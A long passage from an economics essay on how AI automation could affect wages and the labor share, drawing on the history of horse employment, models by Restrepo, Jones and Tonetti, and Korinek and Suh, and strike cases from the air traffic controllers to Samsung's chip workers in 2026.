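Ricardo described a small-scale version of this problem in a later chapter of his book, where he admitted that he had been wrong to think machinery always benefits workers. He imagined a farmer with 100 men who discovers that the food of 50 of them would bring a better return if he fed it to horses. The farmer switches, and unless his income grows enough to employ the 50 men as well, they become redundant. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior replied that a machine can consume workers' supplies in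 this way only if it is a horse or an ox, which he called "animated machines". His answer was reassuring in an age of steam engines, which burned coal, but it is less reassuring for data centers, which use electricity and land that people also need.

### The fate of the horse

People who doubt that comparative advantage will save human workers usually point to horses, which lost their jobs to machines. The economist Wassily Leontief was already making this comparison in 1966.

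*Learning more from horse employment history* points out that new technology increased demand for horses' work for centuries. A horse on a towpath could move 50 times as much cargo as one pulling a cart, but canals made transport so cheap that demand for it soared, and horses stayed in work. Railways cut the number of stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The US horse population had nevertheless fallen 85 percent from its peak by 1960, even though someone writing in 1900 could have cited this history as proof that machines create work for horses.

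Horses still had a comparative advantage when tractors replaced them. In the essay's example, a tractor can plow 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles of freight, and a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with three acres to plow can have the horse plow one of them and sell the 10 ton-miles of hauling that the tractor can do instead. If that hauling brings in less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

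Cheaper feed did not keep horses in work. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, as tractors spread, but a horse also needed a stable, a vet and much of the farmer's time. Smith notes that in towns, the land under the stables became too valuable to use for horses. Something similar could happen to people if AI made food and manufactured goods cheaper while raising the price of housing and energy.

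### Why people might do better

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people are in a stronger position than horses were. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he notes that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of output for at least 200 years, during which machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. Low-skilled workers' incomes have also risen over the past few centuries, even as they competed with a growing number of people who were better than them at every task. This precedent applies to AI only if AI workers are scarce in the way that skilled people are. A reader of Tabarrok's follow-up essay objected that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce another human worker, but about 20 minutes to start another AI.

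In that follow-up, *What about the horses*, Tabarrok argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything, whereas AI will be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. An AI might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Extra AI then raises what people can produce, because each person who takes on economics frees AI for programming. Tabarrok concedes that wages may still fall if the things people make become cheap enough. Uneven abilities therefore protect wages only if AI also stays expensive. In the care example, AI is worth 1,000 people at briefs and only 100 at visits, but cheap compute still pushes the wage down to ten cents.

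Engines were not such perfect substitutes either. The first tractors were huge and could plow but not work between rows of growing crops. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules. Horses kept the jobs that machines did badly until engineers improved the machines.

Tabarrok's better argument is that people can use new tools and horses cannot. Farmers still earn a living although food has become far cheaper, because tractors let each of them grow much more. For this to continue, the tools that help people must improve nearly as fast as the AI that works without them. In a simple model from the horse history, if technology that assists people improves by 1 or 2 percent a year and full automation by more than 10 percent, investors move their money into full automation, and human labor eventually becomes obsolete.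 If the two improve at more similar rates, wages can stay above subsistence indefinitely.

People also own the AI, at least for now, and Tabarrok expects them to spend the proceeds on things other people make. Horses owned nothing, and the savings from tractors and trucks went mostly to goods and services that horses could not provide. This reply depends on what the owners want to buy, which Imas and Trammell disagree about in their debate on the human touch. Tabarrok notes that it could fail if people live largely in virtual reality and spend their money on status goods made by AI. In that case, people with enough shares could still live comfortably on the income from them, but this would do nothing for the wages of people who own little.

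Cheap, capable robots would undermine several of these arguments. In Tabarrok's worst case, robots reach human ability while AI stops getting smarter. People would then face competition in physical work without much new technology or wealth to compensate. He considers this possible but unlikely.

### What the principle proves

The theory of comparative advantage shows that two producers with different opportunity costs can both gain from trade, provided that trading costs are low enough. In the care example, a person who makes a visit instead of writing a brief gives up one brief but frees enough compute for ten, a net gain of nine. This holds however good the AI becomes, as long as the ratios stay the same.

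The nine briefs are worth $9 when compute is expensive and $0.09 when it is cheap, so comparative advantage sets no floor under wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* likewise argues that in the near future people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's pay.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee everyone a job either. Textbook versions usually assume that everyone works and cover only who should do what. A real employer also has to train, supervise and insure a worker, and will not hire one for a gain of nine cents. Even without those costs, people may turn down the work because they have something better to do. In a numerical example by Imas and colleagues, 12 specialists keep their jobs alongside an AI that has just passed the threshold of superintelligence, because they are willing to work for as little as a quarter of what it costs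 to run one copy of the AI. If the minimum they accept is equal to that cost, all 12 lose their jobs at once to a much weaker AI with less than half their skill in their own specialty.

Finally, comparative advantage gives workers no power over the terms of the trade. When compute rents for $10 a day, a client can get an AI visit for 10 cents if a human visitor asks for 11. If every human visitor refused to work, the AI's owners could replace them by giving up ten briefs per visit, as long as they had enough compute and robots. The workers could bargain only over the value of those briefs, because their refusal would not stop care.

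## What happens to pay when the last essential tasks are automated?

In the care example, AI could already make visits, and the cost of those visits set a ceiling on the human wage. Wages have no such ceiling when production needs a task that machines cannot do at any price. People who do that task can earn more and more as machines improve at everything else, until machines can do it too.

### Why the last human task can pay so well

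Suppose that all production takes two tasks, and output Y depends on the amounts of each, X₁ and X₂:

Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

Machines do the first task and one unit of labor does the second, so X₂ is 1. Output follows the formula from the earlier walkout example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If X₁ is also 1, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and workers get 50 percent of output. If machines then do ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.82, the wage to 1.65 and the labor share to 91 percent. Workers earn more, even though they are no better at their task, because machines now do so much of the first task that the second limits output. The machines' owners earn only a third of what they did before, despite selling ten times as much.

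A familiar version of this is Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay has still risen, because orchestras compete for workers against industries where machines keep raising productivity. Concerts, teaching and nursing therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Customers pay more, but the workers benefit, and their share of total spending also grows if buyers cannot easily switch to something else.

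Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the essential tasks that people still do "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output grows by a factor of

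(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Perfect automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by just under a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, and GDP would more than triple at a value of 0.75. The formula assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, so the gain would be larger if they moved into the remaining work.

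In the long run, the labor share of income in this model depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If people must always do a few percent of all tasks, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, the labor share approaches 100 percent, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines eventually do everything, the labor share falls to zero and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the human tasks dwindle without ever running out, and workers keep a little under two-thirds of income.

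Jones and Tonetti simulated all three futures using historical data on US business. Growth is almost the same in each for the next 75 years, so people living through that period could not tell from growth figures which future was coming. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The futures diverge much sooner, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks. Both versions rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated in the past, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

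### More time for the human part of a job

Automation can also make the human part of a single job more valuable. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, builds on the idea that when the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, one badly done task can ruin the whole job. The idea is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Suppose a lawyer splits the day evenly between reviewing documents and planning strategy, and the quality of each task equals the fraction of the day spent on it. The value of the work is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI takes over the review at the same quality of 0.5, the lawyer can spend the whole day on strategy, and the value doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though the AI reviews documents no better than the lawyer did. An AI with a review quality of only 0.3 would still raise the value, to 0.3.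 Gans and Goldfarb call this effect the focus mechanism.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans interprets a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI takes over 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". That remaining 10 percent could grow to fill the working day and pay better. But clients may not want ten times as much legal work, for example, in which case law firms will need fewer lawyers.

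Pay also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans cites David Autor and Neil Thompson, who studied whether machines do the more expert or the less expert part of a job. Software that does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping leaves the clerk with the exceptions and the problem-solving. Fewer people qualify for that job, so pay can rise while employment falls. If AI does the hardest part instead, more people can do the rest, and pay can fall while employment rises.

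If AI becomes able to plan strategy too, at a quality of 0.9, a client can get 0.45 without a lawyer. The lawyer then adds only 0.05, whereas before the work was worth nothing without one. Gans thinks pay is hard to predict at this stage because a worker may be contributing more than ever while the employer's alternative is also improving.

### When machines learn the last task

The two-task economy shows what happens to wages across a whole economy. Suppose machines need one unit of compute for each unit of the first task, and then become able to do the second task with ten units of compute for each unit of the task.

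| Compute | Wage if only people can do task 2 | Labor share | Wage if machines can do it too | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 91% | 1.15 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 99% | 1.15 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | over 99% | 1.15 | 1% |

The wage levels off at about 1.15 because each worker now saves ten units of compute, and each unit of compute can produce about 0.115 units of output. The labor share becomes 10/(Q + 10), where Q is the amount of compute. With a human bottleneck, total output can never exceed 2. Without one, it reaches 117 with 1,000 units of compute, but none of the extra output goes to people for their work.

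Whether workers take a pay cut depends on when the software for the second task becomes available. If it exists from the start, nobody uses it until there are about 3.2 units of compute, because people are cheaper. By then the wage has risen to 1.15, and it stays there. If the software arrives only when there are 100 units, the wage drops from 1.96 to 1.15, a loss of 41 percent. The later the software arrives, the more workers earn beforehand and the larger their pay cut.

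Restrepo distinguishes two paths. When compute is scarce, automation comes gradually, workers move to other tasks as machines take over the easier ones, and total wages rise smoothly. When automation instead depends on a better algorithm, firms adopt it as soon as it works, and wages jump up or down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise describes the extra pay for tasks that machines can't do as "precarious". It argues that these tasks are protected by the difficulty of measuring them, so one breakthrough in measurement can push their pay toward the cost of compute.

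High pay also gives firms a reason to look for that breakthrough. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data. Automation eventually reaches every task and outweighs the Baumol effect, so production is left entirely to capital.

In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital received about a third of US business income in 1950, 1975 and 2000, but 42 percent in 2023. This is consistent with two forces that balanced each other for decades and may no longer do so. Automation could have caused the increase, but so could weaker unions and more powerful companies.

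### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo shows that wages hit the same kind of ceiling in an economy with any number of tasks and skills. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all work with a finite amount of compute, which varies by task, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy machines use as part of compute.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A bottleneck task must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. A supplementary task can stay the same size while the economy grows without limit, and its price stays bounded. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, and the work of judges and perhaps academic economists as examples.

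Machines eventually work on every bottleneck, even where people have a comparative advantage, because the number of people is limited. If AI did ever more of some essential tasks while people did a constant amount of the others, the economy would come to resemble the haulage firm with a hundred trucks and three drivers. Using compute to drive the trucks would then add more than buying another truck. People can keep driving alongside the machines, but their number no longer limits deliveries.

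From then on, the contributions of people and compute simply add up. If AI needs α units of compute to do a worker's task, employing that worker has the same effect as owning α more units of compute. With L such workers, the economy has the equivalent of Q + αL units. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output, so production becomes

Y = A × (Q + αL)

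where A is the output from one unit of compute. In the two-task economy, α is 10 and A is about 0.115. Before machines could do both tasks, more compute made each worker more productive, which is how the wage rose from 0.5 to 1.65. Now a new data center adds the same output whether or not anyone comes to work, and a worker adds the same output however many data centers there are.

The wage is therefore A × α, the value of the compute the worker saves. People who can do several tasks earn the most at the task that takes AI the most compute.

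Workers whose supplementary tasks stay entirely human earn less than it would cost to replace them, because there are enough of them to keep wages low. Their jobs are secure only while their pay stays below that cost, since someone would automate the work if they earned more. Fortune (2026) reported this part of the model as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

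The labor share is at most αL/(Q + αL), which tends to zero as compute grows. To illustrate how far it could fall, Restrepo compares human brains with computers. There are a few billion brains, each of which might perform up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and he cites an estimate that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ per second.

By his figures, this point is also a long way off. He estimates that today's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁶ each would perform 8 × 10²⁵, so compute would have to grow 80,000-fold just to bring the labor share down to half. But AI may not need as much computing power as a brain. If it could do a person's hardest task with a thousandth of a brain's computing power, 80-fold growth would be enough.

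### Do workers gain or lose?

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before any automation. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced what people produced before. A competitive economy already employs workers where they add the most to output, so the move could not raise total output. The workers therefore already add at least as much as they would produce in the zone. In the two-task economy, people would produce 0.5 if they did both tasks without machines, but they earn 1.15 with AGI.

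The proof concerns workers as a group, so some individuals could still lose. It also assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs, but people in the zone might have to compete with AI for land and energy. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. Even so, workers who own no land could be worse off.

Thompson and colleagues object that the comparison should start from the partial automation workers live with today, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from moving to full automation. The two-task economy supports this objection. Workers there earn 1.15 under full automation, which is more than the 0.5 they would earn with no machines but much less than the 1.96 they earn when they are the bottleneck.

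They also think workers might not receive their marginal product. The owners of AI companies could become so rich that they gain overwhelming political power and change how the economy distributes income. The compute cost would still cap wages, but competition between employers might no longer keep wages close to that cap.

Wages in Restrepo's model can still rise if technology improves. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, so a unit of compute produces more and more output. His formula implies that a worker's pay then grows at the same rate as technology. For example, if compute grew by 30 percent a year and technology by 10 percent, wages would grow by 10 percent and output by 40 percent. People could become rich from their work even as wages fell toward zero as a share of total income.

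### Wages can collapse before machines do everything

Pay can also collapse while people still have some tasks to themselves, as Korinek and Suh show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital and one unit of labor, and the elasticity between tasks is only 0.2. The amounts of capital and labor stay fixed while machines become able to do more tasks. Their formula gives these results:

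| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by 85 percent while the machines' share of tasks goes from 83 to 91 percent. At the end, people are still needed for one task in eleven, but this no longer keeps wages high because all the workers have crowded into those few tasks and labor is no longer scarcer than capital. If machines could do still more, some people would have to compete with them directly. Wages end up back at their level before any automation because the example leaves out other technological progress.

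More capital would delay the collapse. With a hundred units of capital per unit of labor, wages would not reach their lowest point until machines could do 99 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which spreads capital over more tasks, and investment, which adds capital. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough very complex ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people save.

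One study simulated full automation within 20 years and within five, a range based on a 2023 forecast by Hinton. Output grew about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed as the economy approached full automation. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of cognitive work but leaves many harder tasks unautomated. Wages collapse there too, then recover after investment catches up. A wage collapse would therefore not prove that human labor had permanently lost its value.

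Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society could reserve for people even after machines can do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and wages growing. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but society would give up a growing fraction of output.

In both models, people and machines end up as substitutes, and workers earn what the equivalent machinery would. Wages move smoothly in Restrepo's model because it assumes that automation happens only after compute becomes plentiful, whereas they crash in Korinek and Suh's example because automation outpaces the accumulation of capital.

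### What if compute stops growing?

A labor share near zero requires enormous amounts of compute, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing at its past rate. The quality-adjusted price of ordinary processors fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

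Better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. In Restrepo's terms, better algorithms reduce α, so machines can replace a worker with less compute, which lowers the ceiling on that worker's pay.

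Their objection to constant returns also partly concerns limits to growth. Doubling the number of workers and data centers may not double output if rare earth minerals run short. Restrepo's formula also combines production with what people want, and richer people don't want twice as much of everything. That helps workers only if Imas is right about the demand for human services.

A shortage of savings could also slow automation. Workers' savings pay for part of today's investment, so automation that cut wages too early could reduce its own funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses the term "breakaway" for the point after which savings from capital and AI income can fund further automation without workers' savings.

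Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that workers could keep a substantial share of income forever if an essential physical task took infinite compute to automate, or if compute stopped growing before there was enough to automate it. Either condition changes Restrepo's result. Bara presents the argument as relaxing an assumption that all tasks take the same amount of compute to automate, but Restrepo's model already lets that amount differ between tasks.

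In Bara's numerical example, output depends equally on a cognitive task and a physical task that takes ten million times as much compute. Compute grows by about 22 percent a year, so machines can take over the cognitive task after about 12 years and the physical one after about 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income.

The 92-year wait depends heavily on these inputs. It would be only 27 years if compute doubled every year. But the example compares an estimate of the whole world's AI compute with about half a million full-time workers, and replacing more people would take longer. Bara also has the labor share reach zero by year 100, which is too early. Compute would then be only about five times the amount needed to match the workers, so Restrepo's formula would still put the labor share at around 17 percent.

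An infinite cost is hard to defend, because a human body does physical work on about 100 watts. A limit on compute is more plausible, but it would protect workers only if compute stopped growing before there was enough for machines to do the essential physical tasks. Nobody knows how much that would take.

### Higher pay from a smaller share

Pay can rise even as the labor share falls. In the walkout example with an elasticity of 2, the wage rose to five and a half times its starting level while the labor share fell from 50 to 9 percent.

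In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and 11 other industrialized countries, so further automation should raise average wages. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises wages by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

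The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. The calculation uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked, and assumes that the overall level of technology stays the same when the labor share changes. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would have made that logarithm negative, which could have reversed the result. The calculation also assumes competitive markets, and the paper notes that wages should fall if companies use market power to reduce the labor share.

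Autor and Kausik's historical data come from economies in which workers received more than half of output, so the data are a weak guide to what would happen at a labor share of 5 percent. But in Restrepo's model, too, wages can hold steady or rise while the labor share goes to zero.

Average pay can mislead when the number of jobs is shrinking. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job still goes to a person as long as at least one of its core tasks needs one. Near full automation, total labor income can fall because fewer of these jobs remain, even if average pay in them holds steady or rises. Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, and automation leaves only 20 of them employed, at $80,000 each. Average pay among workers rises by 60 percent, but total labor income falls from $5 million to $1.6 million.

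## When does a remaining worker have leverage as well as a wage?

Skilled workers, like the fruit pickers who could leave a harvest to rot, can have more leverage than their pay suggests, but only if they act together.

### Ten jobs and a hundred qualified people

Suppose a power plant needs ten controllers, and 100 people are qualified. The plant earns $100,000 a day, and each of the 100 would work for as little as $100 a day. Anyone who asks for $150 loses the job to someone who asks for $120, so competition pushes pay down to $100. The plant cannot run without controllers, yet the ten it hires receive only $1,000 a day between them.

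If 91 of the 100 agree to stay away, only nine are left and the plant stops, so the 91 can demand far more. If they win half of the plant's earnings and share the money equally, each gets about $550 a day, including those with no work to do. Their skills haven't changed, so the increase comes entirely from acting together.

Such a coalition is fragile. If one member defects, ten people are outside it, enough to run the plant again. The owner could offer the defector $10,000 a day and still be far better off. Training one new controller would also end the strike. If all 100 had joined, the owner would need ten defectors or trainees. This is why Mohseni's result about chokepoints applies only to a group that controls the whole supply.

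### A walkout before and after automation

In the two-task economy, machines do the first task and one unit of labor does the second. The table shows the results with 100 units of compute, first when only people can do the second task and then when machines can do it too. In the latter case, it takes ten units of compute to replace all the workers.

| | Only people can do task 2 | Machines can do it too |
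|---|---|---|
| Output with the workers | 1.98 | 12.7 |
| Output without them | 0 | 11.5 |
| Workers' total pay | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Owners' income with the workers | 0.02 | 11.5 |
| Owners' income without them | 0 | 11.5 |

Automating the second task cuts the workers' leverage much more than it cuts their pay. A walkout used to stop all production and now reduces it by 9 percent. The owners lose nothing on net from a walkout, because they save exactly as much in wages as they lose in output. Workers who organize therefore cannot get more than they would earn by competing with one another.

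In the first column, the workers could gain little more money, because competition for scarce labor already gives them 99 percent of output. But a walkout would leave the owners with no income, so the workers could still use one to demand other things, such as a say in how the owners use the machines.

The second column assumes that machines can take over at once. If the owners needed a year to build the equipment, a walkout would stop production for that year. Workers can therefore keep their leverage after an engineer has invented a machine to replace them, until their employer can put it to work.

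### When workers can win a large raise

Employers can usually reduce their need for striking workers. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), used a strike by plasterers to explain when a group can still win a large raise. Builders must need plasterers and have no good substitute at a moderate price, and people must want houses enough to pay more for them.

Plasterers have more leverage if their pay is a small part of the cost of a house. If it is 4 percent, a 50 percent raise adds only 2 percent to the total. They can also get more if other suppliers will accept less. Bricklayers with no other work available may accept lower pay while building is slow, which leaves more money for the plasterers. One group's leverage can therefore come partly at the expense of other workers.

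John Hicks, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), worked out the mathematics and found that being a small part of the cost does not always help. If the employer can buy as much of the other inputs as it likes at a constant price, his formula becomes

elasticity of demand for the workers = κη + (1 − κ)σ

Here κ is the workers' share of costs, η is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the workers and other inputs. The formula gives roughly the percentage of jobs lost when pay rises by 1 percent, and the table applies it to a 10 percent raise.

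| | Jobs lost if workers are 10% of costs | Jobs lost if workers are 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have alternatives, employer does not (η = 2, σ = 0.2) | 3.8% | 11% |
| Employer has alternatives, customers do not (η = 0.5, σ = 2) | 18.5% | 12.5% |

When workers account for little of the cost, a raise barely changes the price customers pay, so the workers' leverage depends almost entirely on how easily the employer can replace them. Hicks concluded that it is "important to be unimportant" only when customers can replace the product more easily than the employer can replace the workers. Economists argued about this for decades, and Peirson (1988) called the debate very confused in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*.

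AI can move a group of workers from the first row of the table to the second. If claims checkers account for 2 percent of an insurer's costs, they have a strong bargaining position while only people can do the checking. Once software can do it, their small share of costs no longer protects them.

### How long each side can hold out

Hicks also explained how an employer decides whether to give in, by comparing the cost of the raise with the cost of the strike it would prevent. Leaving out interest and the wages the employer saves during a strike, a rough version is

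largest yearly concession = daily loss × expected days of strike ÷ years the agreement lasts

Suppose a strike would cost a factory $1 million a day and last 60 days, and the agreement runs for three years. The employer should be willing to concede up to $20 million a year to avoid it. If the employer could train replacements or install a working AI system in six days, that figure would fall to $2 million, even if the workers were just as productive and well paid as before.

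A strike also ends when the workers run out of money. Hicks pointed to three sources of support: the union's funds, members' savings and shopkeepers' willingness to give credit. High unemployment makes a strike harder to sustain because strikers cannot find other work in the meantime and the employer can recruit from the unemployed. In a heavily automated economy, even workers with rare skills might have this problem if the unemployed could learn those skills quickly.

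Income that does not depend on work would help strikers hold out. New York and New Jersey already pay unemployment benefits to people on long strikes, and a basic income would have a similar effect. It would also make bad jobs easier to turn down.

Hicks thought most strikes resulted from misjudgment, since both sides would do better to agree in advance on the terms a strike would produce. Unions with leverage may therefore rarely need to strike, so a list of strikes leaves out many of their successes.

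### Controllers, writers and dockworkers

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 US air traffic controllers walked out, demanding a $10,000 raise and a 32-hour week. Their skills took years to learn, and roughly three-quarters of the workforce took part, but they lost completely. Federal employees may not legally strike, and President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then fired the more than 11,000 who did not. In October the government stripped their union of the right to represent them.

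The Federal Aviation Administration kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and the staff who stayed at work. It also restricted the number of flights, much as Marshall's builders could use less plaster. Within about a week, airlines were flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedules. The controllers were hard to replace, and rebuilding the workforce took years. The government won because it could run a smaller service in the meantime and was willing to accept the losses.

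Hollywood's writers could strike legally, and in 2023 AI was not good enough to replace them. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work on May 2 and stayed out for 148 days. The studios had a stock of finished scripts and unreleased shows, so the strike hurt them only gradually until July, when actors also walked out and most filming stopped. The guild estimated that the final agreement was worth $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike.

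Under the agreement, studios cannot treat AI output as literary material, so they cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They must disclose when material they give writers comes from AI, and they cannot require writers to use AI. But they do not have to commission any particular number of scripts. The guild counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. The strike and the end of the streaming boom, neither of which the AI rules could affect, probably explain most of the fall.

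The International Longshoremen's Association won faster. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers in the union closed ports from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan estimated that the strike could cost the US economy up to $5 billion a day, or more than $100,000 per striker. This probably overstates the loss, since much of the cargo would only have arrived late. But dockworkers' top base rate was $39 an hour, so the potential damage was far greater than the strikers' pay.

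President Biden declined to seek a court order suspending the strike. After three days, the employers raised their proposed pay increase over six years from nearly 50 percent to about 62 percent, and the dockworkers returned to work while talks on automation continued.

The two sides settled those talks in January 2025, and members ratified the contract in February. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment until September 2030. Employers may introduce some semi-automated cranes, but only with staffing guarantees. Highly automated terminals already operate in Rotterdam and Long Beach, so part of the East Coast dockworkers' leverage comes from the contract. They can keep the ban only if they are strong enough to win it again in 2030 or if politicians protect it.

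### Samsung's chip workers

In the spring of 2026, Samsung Electronics' profits were soaring because of the AI boom, so a strike would be very expensive for the company, as Hicks would have expected. The union wanted 15 percent of operating profit for employees of the chip division. Nearly 48,000 members planned to walk out for 18 days, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). 권's *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* (2026) reports that the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, had said a strike of that length would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit.

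Samsung settled 90 minutes before the strike was due to begin. The deal gave workers 10.5 percent of profits and an average raise of 6.2 percent, according to Turning Point's *Samsung Union Puts Strike on Hold as Members Vote on Draft Agreement* (2026). This meant bonuses of more than $400,000 for some employees, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

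Samsung appears to have conceded more than the strike would have cost it. Choi's figures imply a profit of a trillion won a day. At that rate, 10.5 percent of a year's profit is about 38 days' profit, twice what an 18-day strike would destroy. But Samsung would have paid some bonuses anyway, and a strike could have driven away customers or led to further strikes.

Competition for staff probably mattered too. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) traces the dispute to a bonus system at the rival chipmaker SK hynix. Employees there share 10 percent of operating profit, which could come to about 700 million won each for 2026 (Nam, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, 2026). Samsung's 10.5 percent is close to that share, so competition for staff may explain the size of its bonuses as much as the threat of a strike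 does.

The victory split the workforce. Employees in the division that makes phones and appliances got a settlement payment of 6 million won, about a hundredth of the largest chip bonuses. According to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026), roughly 18,000 workers left the union, and it lost its majority status. Workers who can stop the most profitable part of a company gain little by sharing the proceeds with colleagues who cannot, but they may need those colleagues' support later.

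The government also became less accommodating. The labor minister attended the signing of the deal in May, but in September the ministry issued guidelines under which employers do not have to bargain over bonuses set as a fixed share of profit (The Korea Times, *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining*, 2026). The minister then said that a strike over Samsung's bonuses would be illegal under the new rules, which do not affect agreements already reached (박, *김영훈 "삼성전자 '영업익 N% 성과급' 요구, 쟁의 땐 불법"*, 2026).

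The guidelines also narrow the scope for strikes over AI and factory moves (Lim, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*, 2026). This matters at Hyundai Motor, whose union had declared that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Its members had just ended their longest walkout in a decade with a tentative wage deal (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). They had shown that they could stop production, but they may now find it harder to strike over the introduction of robots.

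### Do good settlements speed up automation?

A generous wage settlement makes it more profitable to replace the workers who won it. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 and replaces one dockworker who works 2,000 hours a year. The machine pays for itself in a little over six years if the dockworker earns $39 an hour, and in about four at $63, the top base rate at the end of the new contract.

Hicks argued that when labor becomes expensive, firms look harder for inventions that save it. Workers are most at risk when this search turns up a method that would have been cheaper even at the old wage, because they cannot get their jobs back by giving up the raise. Hicks thought such inventions were uncommon, but they may be more common with AI, since many firms have yet to try it on work it can already do cheaply.

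Studies of farming and the minimum wage suggest that employers use machines in place of workers when labor becomes scarce or more expensive. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero program, which had brought in hundreds of thousands of Mexican farmworkers a year. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that American farmworkers' wages then rose no faster in the states that had relied most on the program than in other states. Farmers adopted machines for crops where they existed, such as tomatoes, and grew less of some other crops. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found in the same year that a $1 increase in the US minimum wage led to a 0.43 percentage point drop in the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable.

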